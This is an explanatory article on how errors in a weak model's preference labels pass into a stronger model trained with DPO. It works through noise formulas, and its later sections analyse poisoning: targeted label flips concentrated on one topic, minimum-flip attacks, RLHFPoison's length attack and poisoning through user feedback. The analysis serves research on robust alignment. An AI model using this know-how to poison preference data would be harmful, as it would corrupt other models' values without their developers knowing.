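# How errors in a weak model's preference labels reach the stronger model trained on them

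## How a weak model's preference labels are used to train a stronger model

Developers usually train a large language model in three stages. The model first learns to predict text, then learns to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and finally learns from comparisons in which someone has marked the better of two answers to the same prompt. This last stage, called preference alignment, is meant to make the model more helpful and less likely to give harmful answers.

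The comparisons cost money. A model can write two answers to any prompt in seconds, but a person still has to read both and choose. One way to save is to pay people for a modest number of comparisons, train a small and cheap model to imitate their choices, and let the small model mark all the rest. A much larger model then trains on the small model's choices. In its wide sense, weak-to-strong preference optimisation means any arrangement of this sort. (Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, use the phrase more narrowly, for one method of carrying the behaviour of a small aligned model over to a larger one.)

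People compare a limited number of response pairs, and these comparisons form the human-labelled set. A small model, the weak annotator, trains on that set and then labels a larger set of response pairs, the unlabelled pool. A larger model, the strong model, trains on the weak annotator's labels.

If the small human-labelled set contains mistakes, too many judgments of one kind, or planted entries, the weak annotator can learn the fault and repeat it across the whole pool it labels. How much of the fault reaches the strong model depends on its kind. Direct measurements are scarce. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested imbalanced and poisoned labels in an appendix, and most other evidence comes from related settings or from the formulas.

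### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that says which response is better. In an example from *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2025), the prompt is a question about which vegetables offer the most health benefits. One response is a guess of kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. The other is a clarifying question, "Most health benefits, or more specifically, most nutrients?" The human labeller preferred the clarifying question.

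That pair comes from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic and the main one used to test this pipeline. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the data was collected. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn saw two possible replies. In the helpfulness part, they chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, so the other reply is treated as the preferred one when training a harmless model. The interface also recorded the strength of each preference. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the data does not show which of the remaining choices were narrow and which were obvious.

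To learn from such labels, a model needs a link between the quality of a response and the choice a person makes. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $s(x,y)$, and that the probability of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between the scores:

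$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the list of vegetables scores 2.0 and the counter-question scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so about 82 people in 100 should prefer the list. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. A few labels against the better response are normal under this model, because even with correct scores about 18 people in 100 still choose the counter-question.

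Training a scorer means adjusting its parameters so that it assigns high probability to the human labels. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is the negative logarithm of the probability the scorer gives to the label. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the label favours the list and 1.70 if it favours the counter-question. The second label changes the scorer's parameters much more, whether the labeller chose it carefully or clicked it by mistake.

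### Direct preference optimisation

A scorer can rank answers but cannot write them. The older way to get from one to the other is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a scorer, or reward model, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses with high scores, subtracting a penalty when it strays far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate scorer is unnecessary. Their argument starts from the ideal solution of the RLHF problem. For the best model $\pi$, given a reward $r$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (the starting point), the following holds:

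$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is a quantity that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a score that anyone can read off the language model's own probabilities: how much more likely the response has become since the start of training. Rafailov and colleagues call it an implicit reward. With $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the other, the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) for one pair is

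$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. Suppose that after some training the model gives the preferred response twice the probability that the reference gives it, and the other response half. The two logarithms then differ by 1.39. With β at 0.5, the value in Afzali and colleagues' experiments, the bracket is 0.69, the sigmoid is two thirds and the loss is 0.41. If the label were reversed, the same model would have a loss of 1.10, and further training would tend to undo the change. The loss is calculated the same way whether the label is a careful human choice or a small model's guess.

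### From human labels to the strong model in three steps

Afzali and colleagues split a preference dataset at random, normally putting 30% of the pairs in the human-labelled set and 70% in the unlabelled pool. HH-RLHF has 70,781 training pairs after they remove the long ones, so the split gives roughly 21,000 human-labelled pairs and a pool of 49,500. The pairs in the pool also have human labels, but the experimenters hide these from the weak annotator and use them afterwards to check its labels.

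Afzali and colleagues first build the annotator from a small pretrained language model, either Meta's OPT-125M (125 million parameters) or Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B (half a billion). They replace the model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, then train the entire model on the human-labelled set with the Bradley–Terry loss.

In the second step, the annotator scores both responses in every pair in the pool. The response with the higher score becomes $y^+$ and the other becomes $y^-$, however small the gap.

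The third step trains the strong model, which has between 1.3 and 14 billion parameters in these experiments. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on the responses the annotator chose, then applies DPO using the annotator's labels. Unlike standard DPO, this step multiplies each pair's loss by a confidence weight.

$$C = 2\,\Big(\sigma\big(s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)\big) - 0.5\Big)$$

The weight runs from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.1 between the annotator's scores gives a weight of 0.05, a gap of 1.5 gives 0.64, and a gap of 4 gives 0.96. Afzali and colleagues call this method confidence-weighted DPO (CW-DPO). They developed it after noticing that, on HH-RLHF, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better when trained on the annotator's most confident 30% of labels than on all of them. The weight depends only on the annotator's scores, so a wrong label with a wide score gap still gets nearly full weight.

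The annotator's choices reach the strong model twice, first as answers to imitate and then as preferences, and the confidence weight applies only to the preferences. Afzali and colleagues see an advantage in reusing one annotator to label new pairs indefinitely, but this would also carry any fault in the annotator into every later batch.

CW-DPO builds on an earlier method by Tao and Li, which Afzali and colleagues call WS-DPO (weak-LLM-supervised DPO). The two methods have the same outline but differ in two ways. First, Tao and Li's annotator remains an ordinary language model. They fine-tune it on the preferred responses in the human-labelled set, train it further with DPO on the same set, and use its implicit reward as the score. Second, WS-DPO gives every pair in the pool equal weight when training the strong model, regardless of how far apart the annotator's scores are.

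Any comparison of WS-DPO with CW-DPO therefore changes both the annotator and the weighting, and the two papers report different findings on how much the annotator matters. Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the HH-RLHF data with Tao and Li's recipe and as a plain scorer. The recipe produced annotators that matched the human label on 53 to 57% of pairs, compared with 63 to 65% for the plain scorer. Tao and Li report a match of 60.6% for their own OPT-125M annotator. When they replaced it with a conventional reward model, the strong model was about equally good, with an average reward of 4.86 against 4.84. The two teams trained with different settings, which may explain some of this. When CW-DPO outperforms WS-DPO, the cause could be the better annotator, the weights or both.

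### Disagreement rate and gold reward accuracy

This literature commonly uses two measurements, one for the annotator and one for the strong model. The annotator's is the disagreement rate, the share of pairs on which the weak annotator and the human label prefer different responses. An annotator that matches 65% of human labels has a disagreement rate of 35%. Not every disagreement is an error by the annotator. In the vegetable example, Tao and Li's annotator chose the list, while the human label preferred the counter-question. An independent reward model gave the list 6.82 and the counter-question 3.25, and most readers would probably prefer the list too.

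Gold reward accuracy (GRA) is the percentage of test prompts on which the aligned strong model's answer scores higher than the answer from the same model after supervised fine-tuning but before any preference training. An independent "gold" reward model scores both answers. A GRA of 50 means no net improvement. For HH-RLHF, the gold model is one of eight reward models that *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced, which have up to 8 billion parameters. They are trained on a mixture of 40 million preference pairs, curated by people and by language models under human guidance.

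GRA is measured relative to the model's own starting point, and Afzali and colleagues warn that a larger model can have a lower GRA simply because it started from a better place. The starting points also differ between the methods being compared. In the human-label condition, the strong model first imitates responses that people chose, while in the weak-label conditions it imitates responses that the annotator chose. If bad labels also harm this fine-tuning stage, they lower the baseline, and GRA does not include that part of the damage.

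The measure also counts wins but ignores their size. Among the paper's sample answers, one on keeping a nature journal scores 15.44 against −7.88 for the starting model, and one on leaving cookies for Santa scores 7.66 against 1.28, yet each counts as one win. The judge is also a model trained on preference data, with whatever blind spots that data gave it. A GRA of 80 means that this judge usually scores the new answers higher than the old ones. It doesn't measure how often a person would agree or how often the answers are safe.

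### Results with clean labels

The pipeline performs well enough with uncorrupted human labels to be appealing. The table gives Afzali and colleagues' GRA figures, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-14B trained with DPO. The annotator was Qwen2.5-0.5B, and all three columns use the same pool of pairs. TL;DR contains Reddit posts with summaries, and UFB (UltraFeedback Binarized) contains general instructions with model answers.

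| Dataset | Original labels | WS-DPO | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 78.8 | 81.4 | 80.6 |
| TL;DR | 64.2 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| UFB | 78.1 | 78.3 | 80.1 |
| Average | 73.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |

Labels from a model with half a billion parameters trained the strong model at least as well as the original labels did, even though they cost less. The ranking of the three columns is much less certain, because each figure comes from a single training run. When Afzali and colleagues split the HH-RLHF test prompts into three groups, the standard deviation across the groups was between 1.4 and 4.4 points, about as large as the differences in the table. In addition, the original labels for UFB come from GPT-4 rather than people. Without UFB, the averages are 71.5, 73.1 and 73.3, and CW-DPO's lead over WS-DPO nearly vanishes.

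Other results in the paper show the same pattern, with exceptions. When GPT-4 replaces the reward model as judge of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers, the averages are 77.8, 80.7 and 83.1. Smaller strong models gain more from the weighting. Across four Qwen sizes on HH-RLHF, the mean GRA is 67.3 with human labels, 68.1 with WS-DPO and 73.1 with CW-DPO. In a harder comparison, CW-DPO uses only the 30% of human labels that train its annotator, while ordinary DPO uses human labels for the whole dataset. On HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-7B still scores higher with CW-DPO, at 75.2 against 72.7, but OPT-1.3B scores lower, at 69.9 against 71.9. All gaps of this size warrant some caution, because the paper reports 71.1 in one experiment and 61.8 in another for Qwen2.5-7B trained on human HH-RLHF labels.

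Tao and Li had earlier found a similar result using a different measure, the average score from a gold reward model. Over five random splits of HH-RLHF, OPT-1.3B averaged 4.81 when trained on labels from OPT-125M and 4.67 when trained on human labels. Judging by both papers, replacing most of the human labels seems not to visibly harm the strong model on these tests, and sometimes helps it.

The weak annotator, Qwen2.5-0.5B, agrees with human labels on only about 61 to 65% of pairs, while random guessing would agree on 50%. Using a 7-billion-parameter annotator instead of one with half a billion raises the average accuracy only from 62.5 to 65.7%. So more than a third of the labels that train the strong model contradict a person's choice. This rate is tolerable partly because many of the disagreements are about responses of nearly equal quality.

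### Imbalance, random label noise and poisoning

That tolerance was found with clean human labels. The human-labelled set can differ from what its owners intended in several ways, depending on whether any labels are false and whether the false ones follow a pattern.

Imbalance occurs when the labels are correct but one kind of preference is over-represented. For example, a prompt might ask how to break into someone's bank account, with one response that refuses and one that explains how. The correct label marks the refusal as better. But if four fifths of the human-labelled set looks like this, and only a fifth shows that people prefer a full answer when the question is ordinary, the annotator learns from many examples about harm and few about helpfulness.

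Random label noise means that some labels are reversed, regardless of content. For example, someone asks how to keep a baby's teeth clean. One response suggests a damp cloth or a soft toothbrush, the other says it has no information, and a tired worker clicks on the second by mistake. The next mistake might be on a question about tax law or a cake recipe. Every human-labelled dataset probably contains some of this noise. The contractors whose comparisons trained OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

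Those figures are an upper limit on how well any annotator can match human labels, but they overstate how much of the disagreement is random. People also disagree because they want different things, and they make honest mistakes that follow a pattern. Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. A model can learn this preference because it is regular, even though nobody intended it.

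In a poisoning attack, someone deliberately reverses labels or adds new pairs to teach the model a chosen wrong preference. For example, an attacker could label the explanation as the preferred response to the earlier bank-account prompt and add several hundred similar pairs. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) separates attacks that change the labels on existing pairs from attacks that insert new ones. Poisoning differs from noise in that the attacker chooses the pairs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) starts from this difference and observes that earlier work on unreliable preference data mostly assumed random corruption. A single reversed label looks the same whether it comes from noise or poisoning, but a thousand reversed labels on the same kind of request don't look like noise.

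Quite a few people are in a position to reverse preference labels deliberately, starting with the labellers. About 20 crowdworkers produced some 80% of Anthropic's early data, an average of 4% of the comparisons each. Bai and colleagues selected workers by the quality of their writing and did not filter them by how well their labels agreed with anyone else's. A single prolific worker with an agenda could therefore have reversed close to 5% of the labels, the share at which Afzali and colleagues begin their poisoning tests.

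Outsiders can also influence the preference data. Human comparisons are expensive, so developers reuse public datasets, and Afzali and colleagues suggest using one for the human-labelled set. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone able to insert pairs into such a dataset can influence the models that others train on it, and that a marketing department would have a motive. Companies also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that one user without special access can change a model's behaviour for everybody through this feedback.

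Whoever organises the labelling can skew the set even when every label is true, so a check for false labels would not detect the skew. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies an organiser who decides which person judges which item, using people's past judgments to predict their answers. Everyone judges truthfully and does the same amount of work as before, and each item receives the same number of judgments. In one test, 104 people each judged three chatbot conversations for safety, and a small language model learned from the results. The trained model flagged 15.6% of new conversations as unsafe when the assignments ignored past judgments, and 72.4% when they aimed for a high score. On a different split of the same data, the shift was only from 0 to 5%, so the size of the effect is hard to predict. The study did not train a second, stronger model.

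## How corrupted human labels change the weak annotator

The weak annotator learns win rates from the human labels. If people chose the better response in 90% of a group of pairs that the annotator cannot tell apart, the Bradley–Terry loss for that group is lowest when the annotator gives the better response a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2. If corrupted labels lower that win rate to 70%, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.7, and training moves the annotator toward it. The effect of any corruption therefore depends on how far it shifts the win rate within each group of pairs that the annotator cannot tell apart.

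### Reversals spread evenly across the labels

Let $p$ be the probability that people prefer a given response, and suppose each label then has a probability $e$ of reversal, whatever the pair is about. The response can end up as the winner in two ways. Either it won and the label survived, which has probability $(1-e)p$, or it lost and the label flipped, which has probability $e(1-p)$. Together:

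$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

If each human label is flipped with probability $e$, the expected share of labels favoring a response moves closer to one half, with its distance from one half multiplied by $1-2e$. The response that was ahead stays ahead as long as $e$ is below 0.5. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the annotator learns the opposite of every preference.

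The confidence weight is twice the distance from an even split, so it shrinks by the same factor. With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, the new probability is $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.74$. The annotator still picks the right response, but the weight drops from 0.80 to 0.48 and the score gap from 2.2 to about 1.05. Even a pair on which everybody agrees has a probability of at most 0.8 and a weight of at most 0.60. Every pair loses the same proportion of its weight, so their ranking by confidence does not change.

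This derivation assumes unlimited labels. With a limited number, noise also makes the annotator get some preferences wrong by chance. To be as sure which response is preferred as it would be with clean labels, the annotator needs at least $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, so 21,000 labels with a fifth of them reversed are only as informative as, at most, about 7,600 clean ones. Afzali and colleagues also pass over the training data five times, which can make the effect of noise worse because a model that sees the same reversed label repeatedly can memorise it.

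Experiments broadly agree with the formula. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model's preferences as the correct labels, then added errors at rates from 5 to 50%. They trained a 770-million-parameter language model on these labels with DPO, much as Tao and Li train their annotator. Even at 45% noise, the trained model's answers beat the starting model's more than half the time. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Similarly, in the formula, going from 10 to 20% noise removes a quarter of the remaining signal, and going from 40 to 50% removes all of it. The match is indirect, though, because Gao and colleagues measured how well the model wrote, not how well it ranked responses.

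The original HH-RLHF results may also reflect this averaging. Bai and colleagues compared their own choices on about 320 pairs with those of their crowdworkers and preference models. The largest preference model, trained only on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, as one would expect if part of the workers' error was random and averaged out in training.

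### How noisy human preference labels are

Papers often put the share of wrong preference labels at 20 to 40%, usually citing Gao and colleagues, who compiled the range from earlier results. Only one of those results concerns human labellers. The others are rates at which AI judges and reward models fail to match a reference label, and they range from 15 to about 41%. Because these are model errors, they are weak evidence of how many human labels are wrong.

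The human entry, 19 to 37%, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 people compared chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Two people picked at random agreed 81% of the time when both named a winner (19% disagreement), and 63% of the time when "tie" counted as a third option (37% disagreement). Gao and colleagues describe this disagreement as noise from crowd workers, but the labellers were mostly graduate students, whom the study treated as experts. The questions were also open-ended, so two people could disagree without either being wrong.

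Disagreement and error are different quantities even if every pair does have one right answer. Two labellers who each err independently at rate $e$ disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability $2e(1-e)$. On that assumption:

- The 19% disagreement in the chatbot study implies an error rate of about 11%.
- The 27% disagreement among InstructGPT's contractors implies about 16%.
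- The 37% disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers implies about 25%, or the full 37% if the researchers never erred.

The HH-RLHF figure matters most for this pipeline, but it is unreliable. With about 320 pairs, sampling error alone is around five points in either direction. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their sample was poor, because their preference models were several points less accurate on it than on the whole test set.

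Raw agreement can also make labels look better than they are, because two people who are guessing will often agree. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reanalyzed the human judgments in the chatbot study and found 83% agreement but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.48. Alpha corrects for chance, so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. The usual threshold for reliable labels is 0.8.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a program called Cleanlab to flag probable labelling errors in five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, which consists of Reddit comments and their votes. The two highest figures are hard to accept as flip rates. If 48% of SHP's labels were random reversals, no model could match more than about 52% of unseen labels, yet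 Gao and colleagues list a reward model that matches 74%. Pan and colleagues report 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice its 160,800 pairs, so the program probably judged each response on its own. This may explain part of the high rate, because a good answer can be labelled "rejected" when its rival was better.

Nobody has a firm number for how many human preference labels are wrong. For HH-RLHF, a flip rate of about a quarter seems plausible, though that includes a good deal of honest disagreement. Any new corruption adds to these existing errors. Random flips at rate $p$ scale the signal by $1 - 2p$, and the factors from separate sources of error multiply. If 20% of the labels are already random errors and someone then reverses a random 10% of all labels, the remaining signal is $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, the same as from a single flip rate of 26%.

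### Noise that depends on the pair

In practice, some labels are more likely to be wrong than others, which the discussion so far has ignored. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF data in different orders and averaged the models' score gaps between the two responses in each pair. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average favored the response that the human label had rejected, even though all ten models had trained on that label.

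Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 relabel a separate validation set, which they sorted by the ten models' average gap and split into groups of 500 pairs. GPT-4 matched the human label on 96% of the pairs in the group with the largest gap in favor of that label, 54% where the gap was near zero, and 16% in the group with the largest gap against it. In one example with a gap near zero, a person wants help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running they like and the other asks what kind of program they want, so it's hard to call either choice a mistake. In an example with a large gap in favor of the human label, a person asks for a singer's home address, and one response refuses while the other supplies an address.

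GPT-4 can also be wrong, but a further test suggests that the sorting found real errors. Reward models did worse than chance on the validation set when trained only on the fifth of the data whose labels the ten models most strongly disagreed with, and reversing those labels made the data useful. The method requires most labels in each category to be correct, because otherwise the ten models would disagree with the correct ones.

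In the chatbot study, GPT-4 and the human judges also agreed less often when the models were closer in quality. They agreed on about 70% of comparisons between similar models and on nearly 100% when one model was far better. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of noise with labels that follow $\sigma(\alpha \times \text{gap})$, where the gap is the true difference in quality and a smaller $\alpha$ means a less reliable labeller.

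An annotator trained on such labels learns the true gaps multiplied by $\alpha$. Its preferences keep their direction, as with uniform noise, but its confidence changes differently. For a pair on which 99% of people would agree, uniform noise at 20% lowers the annotator's weight to 0.59, while $\alpha = 0.5$ lowers it only to 0.82. For a pair with $p = 0.9$, the same $\alpha$ lowers the weight to 0.50. This kind of noise mostly reduces confidence where it was already low, which is where the loss does about the least harm.

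Label errors can depend on more than how close the two responses are. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the probability of a flipped label depends on the content of the pair as well as the relation between the responses, and the same model covers both distracted workers and malicious changes. When errors depend on content, the average flip rate no longer determines what the annotator learns.

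### Reversals concentrated in one category

Suppose questions about medicines make up 15% of the human-labelled set. Someone reverses 10% of all the labels in the set, and every reversal falls on a question about medicines. The local flip rate is then $0.10 / 0.15$, or two thirds. For a pair in that category with $p = 0.9$:

$$p' = \tfrac23 + \left(1 - \tfrac43\right) \times 0.9 \approx 0.37$$

The annotator now prefers the worse response, with a probability of 0.63 and a confidence weight of 0.27. The same number of reversals spread over the whole set would have left $p'$ at 0.82, and no preference would have changed direction.

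The annotator's confidence is of little use for detecting this corruption. It falls to zero as the local flip rate approaches one half, then rises again beyond that point, where the annotator prefers the worse response. If the attacker reverses every label in the category, $p'$ is 0.1, and the annotator prefers the worse response with a weight of 0.80, the same weight it previously gave the better one.

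The overall flip rate does not show whether the annotator will learn the wrong preference in a particular category. A category that makes up 1% of a 21,000-pair set contains 210 pairs, so reversing 106 of them, about 0.5% of all labels, makes most of that category's labels wrong. An annotator trained on this set can be reliably wrong about that subject, even though one trained on a set with 20% random errors can learn the right preferences everywhere.

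The formula also assumes that the reversals fall on the category's labels at random. An attacker who reverses only labels that favour the better response changes $p$ more with each reversal. Reversing two thirds of the category's labels this way lowers $p$ from 0.9 to about 0.23, and the preference flips once 40% have been reversed. Where people are nearly evenly divided, reversing a few per cent is enough to flip it. Random noise is harmless on such pairs because it reverses labels in both directions.

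Entezami and Naseh tested something close to this on models about as small as the weak annotators. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025), they assume an attacker who controls the training software and so doesn't need to interfere with the labelling process. They took 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, 25% of which a classifier had marked as containing hate speech, and reversed the labels on a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the marked pairs. They then trained two reward models on each version and measured their accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set.

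| Share of hate-speech labels reversed | Share of all labels reversed | DistilBERT | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| 25% | 6% | 63.7 | 65.6 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.7 | 66.0 |
| 75% | 19% | 59.9 | 63.0 |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1 | 63.4 |

Completely reversing a model's preferences on one topic would lower its overall accuracy by only about this much. If a model is right on 66% of hate-speech pairs and those preferences are reversed, its accuracy on them falls to 34%. If those pairs make up a quarter of the test set, overall accuracy falls by eight points. DistilBERT lost 6.7 points and GPT-2 lost 3.3, so DistilBERT may have learned most of the reversal and GPT-2 perhaps half, unless the test set contains fewer such pairs than the training set. Accuracy in the GPT-2 column does not fall steadily, so differences of half a point are not meaningful.

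Entezami and Naseh also scored 1,284 texts related to the targeted topics, and the models trained on reversed labels generally gave them higher rewards than the clean models did. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would see a drop from 67% to 63%, which is within the range that different training recipes produce. These reward models then guided reinforcement learning rather than labeling data for a second model.

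### When the annotator cannot tell the category apart

A local flip rate has its effect only if the annotator can distinguish the affected pairs from the rest. If it can't distinguish questions about medicines from other questions, the reversals act as 10% noise across all the pairs. Its probability is then 0.82 everywhere, and the attack fails, although it lowers the annotator's confidence somewhat.

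An annotator may also confuse the corrupted category with only some of the clean ones. If it groups the medicine questions with an equal number of untouched questions about diet, the combined flip rate is one third, $p'$ is 0.63, and the better response stays ahead in both categories. If the diet questions make up only 3% of the set, the combined flip rate is 56% and $p'$ is 0.46, so the annotator gets both categories wrong. Merging categories can therefore dilute an attack or spread it, depending on how many clean pairs are mixed in. Correct but unbalanced labels leave the win rates within each category unchanged, so they too do harm where the annotator merges categories, or where it has seen too few examples of one.

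A small model can easily recognize a topic with its own vocabulary or tell a refusal from an answer. Telling sound medical advice from subtly unsound advice is much harder, and a model with 125 million parameters may not represent the difference at all. If it doesn't, no number of reversed labels can teach it to prefer advice because it is unsound. It can still learn a cruder rule that fits the same labels, such as a preference for shorter answers about medicines.

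### The fewest reversals that redirect a reward model

Two theoretical papers study how efficiently an attacker can choose which labels to reverse. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* starts from the fact that each reversal adds a fixed vector to the gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters), whatever the model has learned so far. This is exact for DPO with a log-linear model, where only a final layer of weights learns, and a similar result holds for a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Suppose the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.9. The correct label pulls the parameters towards that response with strength 0.1, since there is little left to learn, and the reversed label pulls the other way with strength 0.9, a change of 1.0. At a probability of 0.6, the strengths are 0.4 and 0.6, and the change is again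 1.0.

Because the vectors are fixed, they add up, and the attacker needs a set of reversals whose sum cancels the pull of the clean labels at the model the attacker wants. The paper derives two limits from this. First, the number of reversals must grow at least in proportion to that pull, so the minimum number doubles when the clean data opposes a preference twice as strongly. Second, the combined effect of the reversals depends on how similar the reversed pairs are to each other. If the pairs are unrelated, the total grows with the square root of the number of reversals, so a hundred reversals can have at most ten times the effect of the strongest single one. If the pairs are nearly identical, a hundred reversals can have up to a hundred times that effect. The local flip rate reflects the same pattern, since reversals reinforce each other more when they are concentrated on similar pairs.

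The experiments in this paper are less informative than the theory. On a subset of 50 SHP comparisons, the researchers picked seven labels, computed the model that reversing them would produce, and made that model the target. Both of their search methods found the same seven labels, and the retrained model was far from the one trained on clean labels. But the researchers had built the target from seven reversals, so they already knew it was reachable. The result therefore does not show that reversing seven labels, or 14% of the total, would be enough to teach any particular harmful preference.

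Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, study more directly how few labels an attacker needs to reverse. When a reward model scores responses with a fixed set of features, its fitted weights depend on the labels only through one total per feature. With 21,000 labels and under a thousand features, many different sets of reversals give the same totals and so the same reward model, which lets an attacker look for the smallest set. Kusaka and colleagues show that this search is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve, and they derive upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of reversals. On artificial data, the method reduced the number of reversals once the labels outnumbered the features by roughly five to one.

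They then applied the method to an existing attack, RLHFPoison, which reverses 5% of the labels so that the trained model writes longer answers. They trained three language models with DPO on two datasets and compared the models' answer lengths with those of a cleanly trained model.

| Dataset | Model | Extra length with 5% reversed | Reversals saved | Extra length after saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
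| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 30% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7B | 108% | 30% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13B | 163% | 20% | 127% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 13% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7B | 29% | 11% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13B | 25% | 8% | 37% |

The more striking numbers are in the third column, where reversing one label in twenty made Llama-2-13B's answers on HH-RLHF more than two and a half times as long. Every pair of answers can be compared on length, and people may well be fairly evenly divided between longer and shorter answers of similar quality, so a modest number of reversals in one direction can shift the overall preference. A preference for unsafe answers would have to overcome much clearer labels. The reductions in the number of reversals are moderate, and on HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini lost half of the effect with 30% fewer reversals.

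Kusaka and colleagues prove that when a model's features stay fixed during training, having more of them can never reduce the number of corrupted labels needed to reach a given target, and may increase it. The savings in the table fit this result, with the smallest for Llama-2-13B, which has the most features. The annotators in this pipeline have far fewer features: 768 for OPT-125M and 896 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, against 3,072 for Phi-3.5-mini. The theorem compares models that can all express the target, so it does not contradict the dilution described earlier. A small annotator is harder to teach a narrow wrong preference, but the preferences it can express should take fewer corrupted labels to plant. This is an inference, because Afzali and colleagues train every layer of the annotator, so its features change during training.

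Both analyses assume an attacker who can read the entire labelled set, knows the model's features and can reverse any label. Someone who controls the training software or publishes the dataset might have nearly that much knowledge and control. A crowdworker who handles 4% of the comparisons sees only those, and would probably have to reverse labels about a chosen topic instead. The share of that topic's labels that are reversed would then determine the outcome.

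## How wrong labels act on the strong model's training

The strong model trains on the annotator's wrong labels in the same way as on the correct ones. Suppose that, for the question about cleaning a baby's teeth, the annotator prefers the reply that offers no information to the one that suggests a damp cloth. DPO then raises the probability of the uninformative reply relative to the useful one. The size of the update depends on what the strong model has already learned.

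### The pull of a single wrong label

Let $m$ be the model's implicit margin on a pair, meaning its implicit reward for the response labelled as better minus its implicit reward for the other. Rafailov and colleagues derive the change that one training step makes to the model's parameters $\theta$. Leaving out the step size, it is

$$-\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

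The bracket pushes the labelled winner up and the labelled loser down, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength of the push. This factor is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when all margins are zero, and falls steadily as the margin grows. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also derives this.

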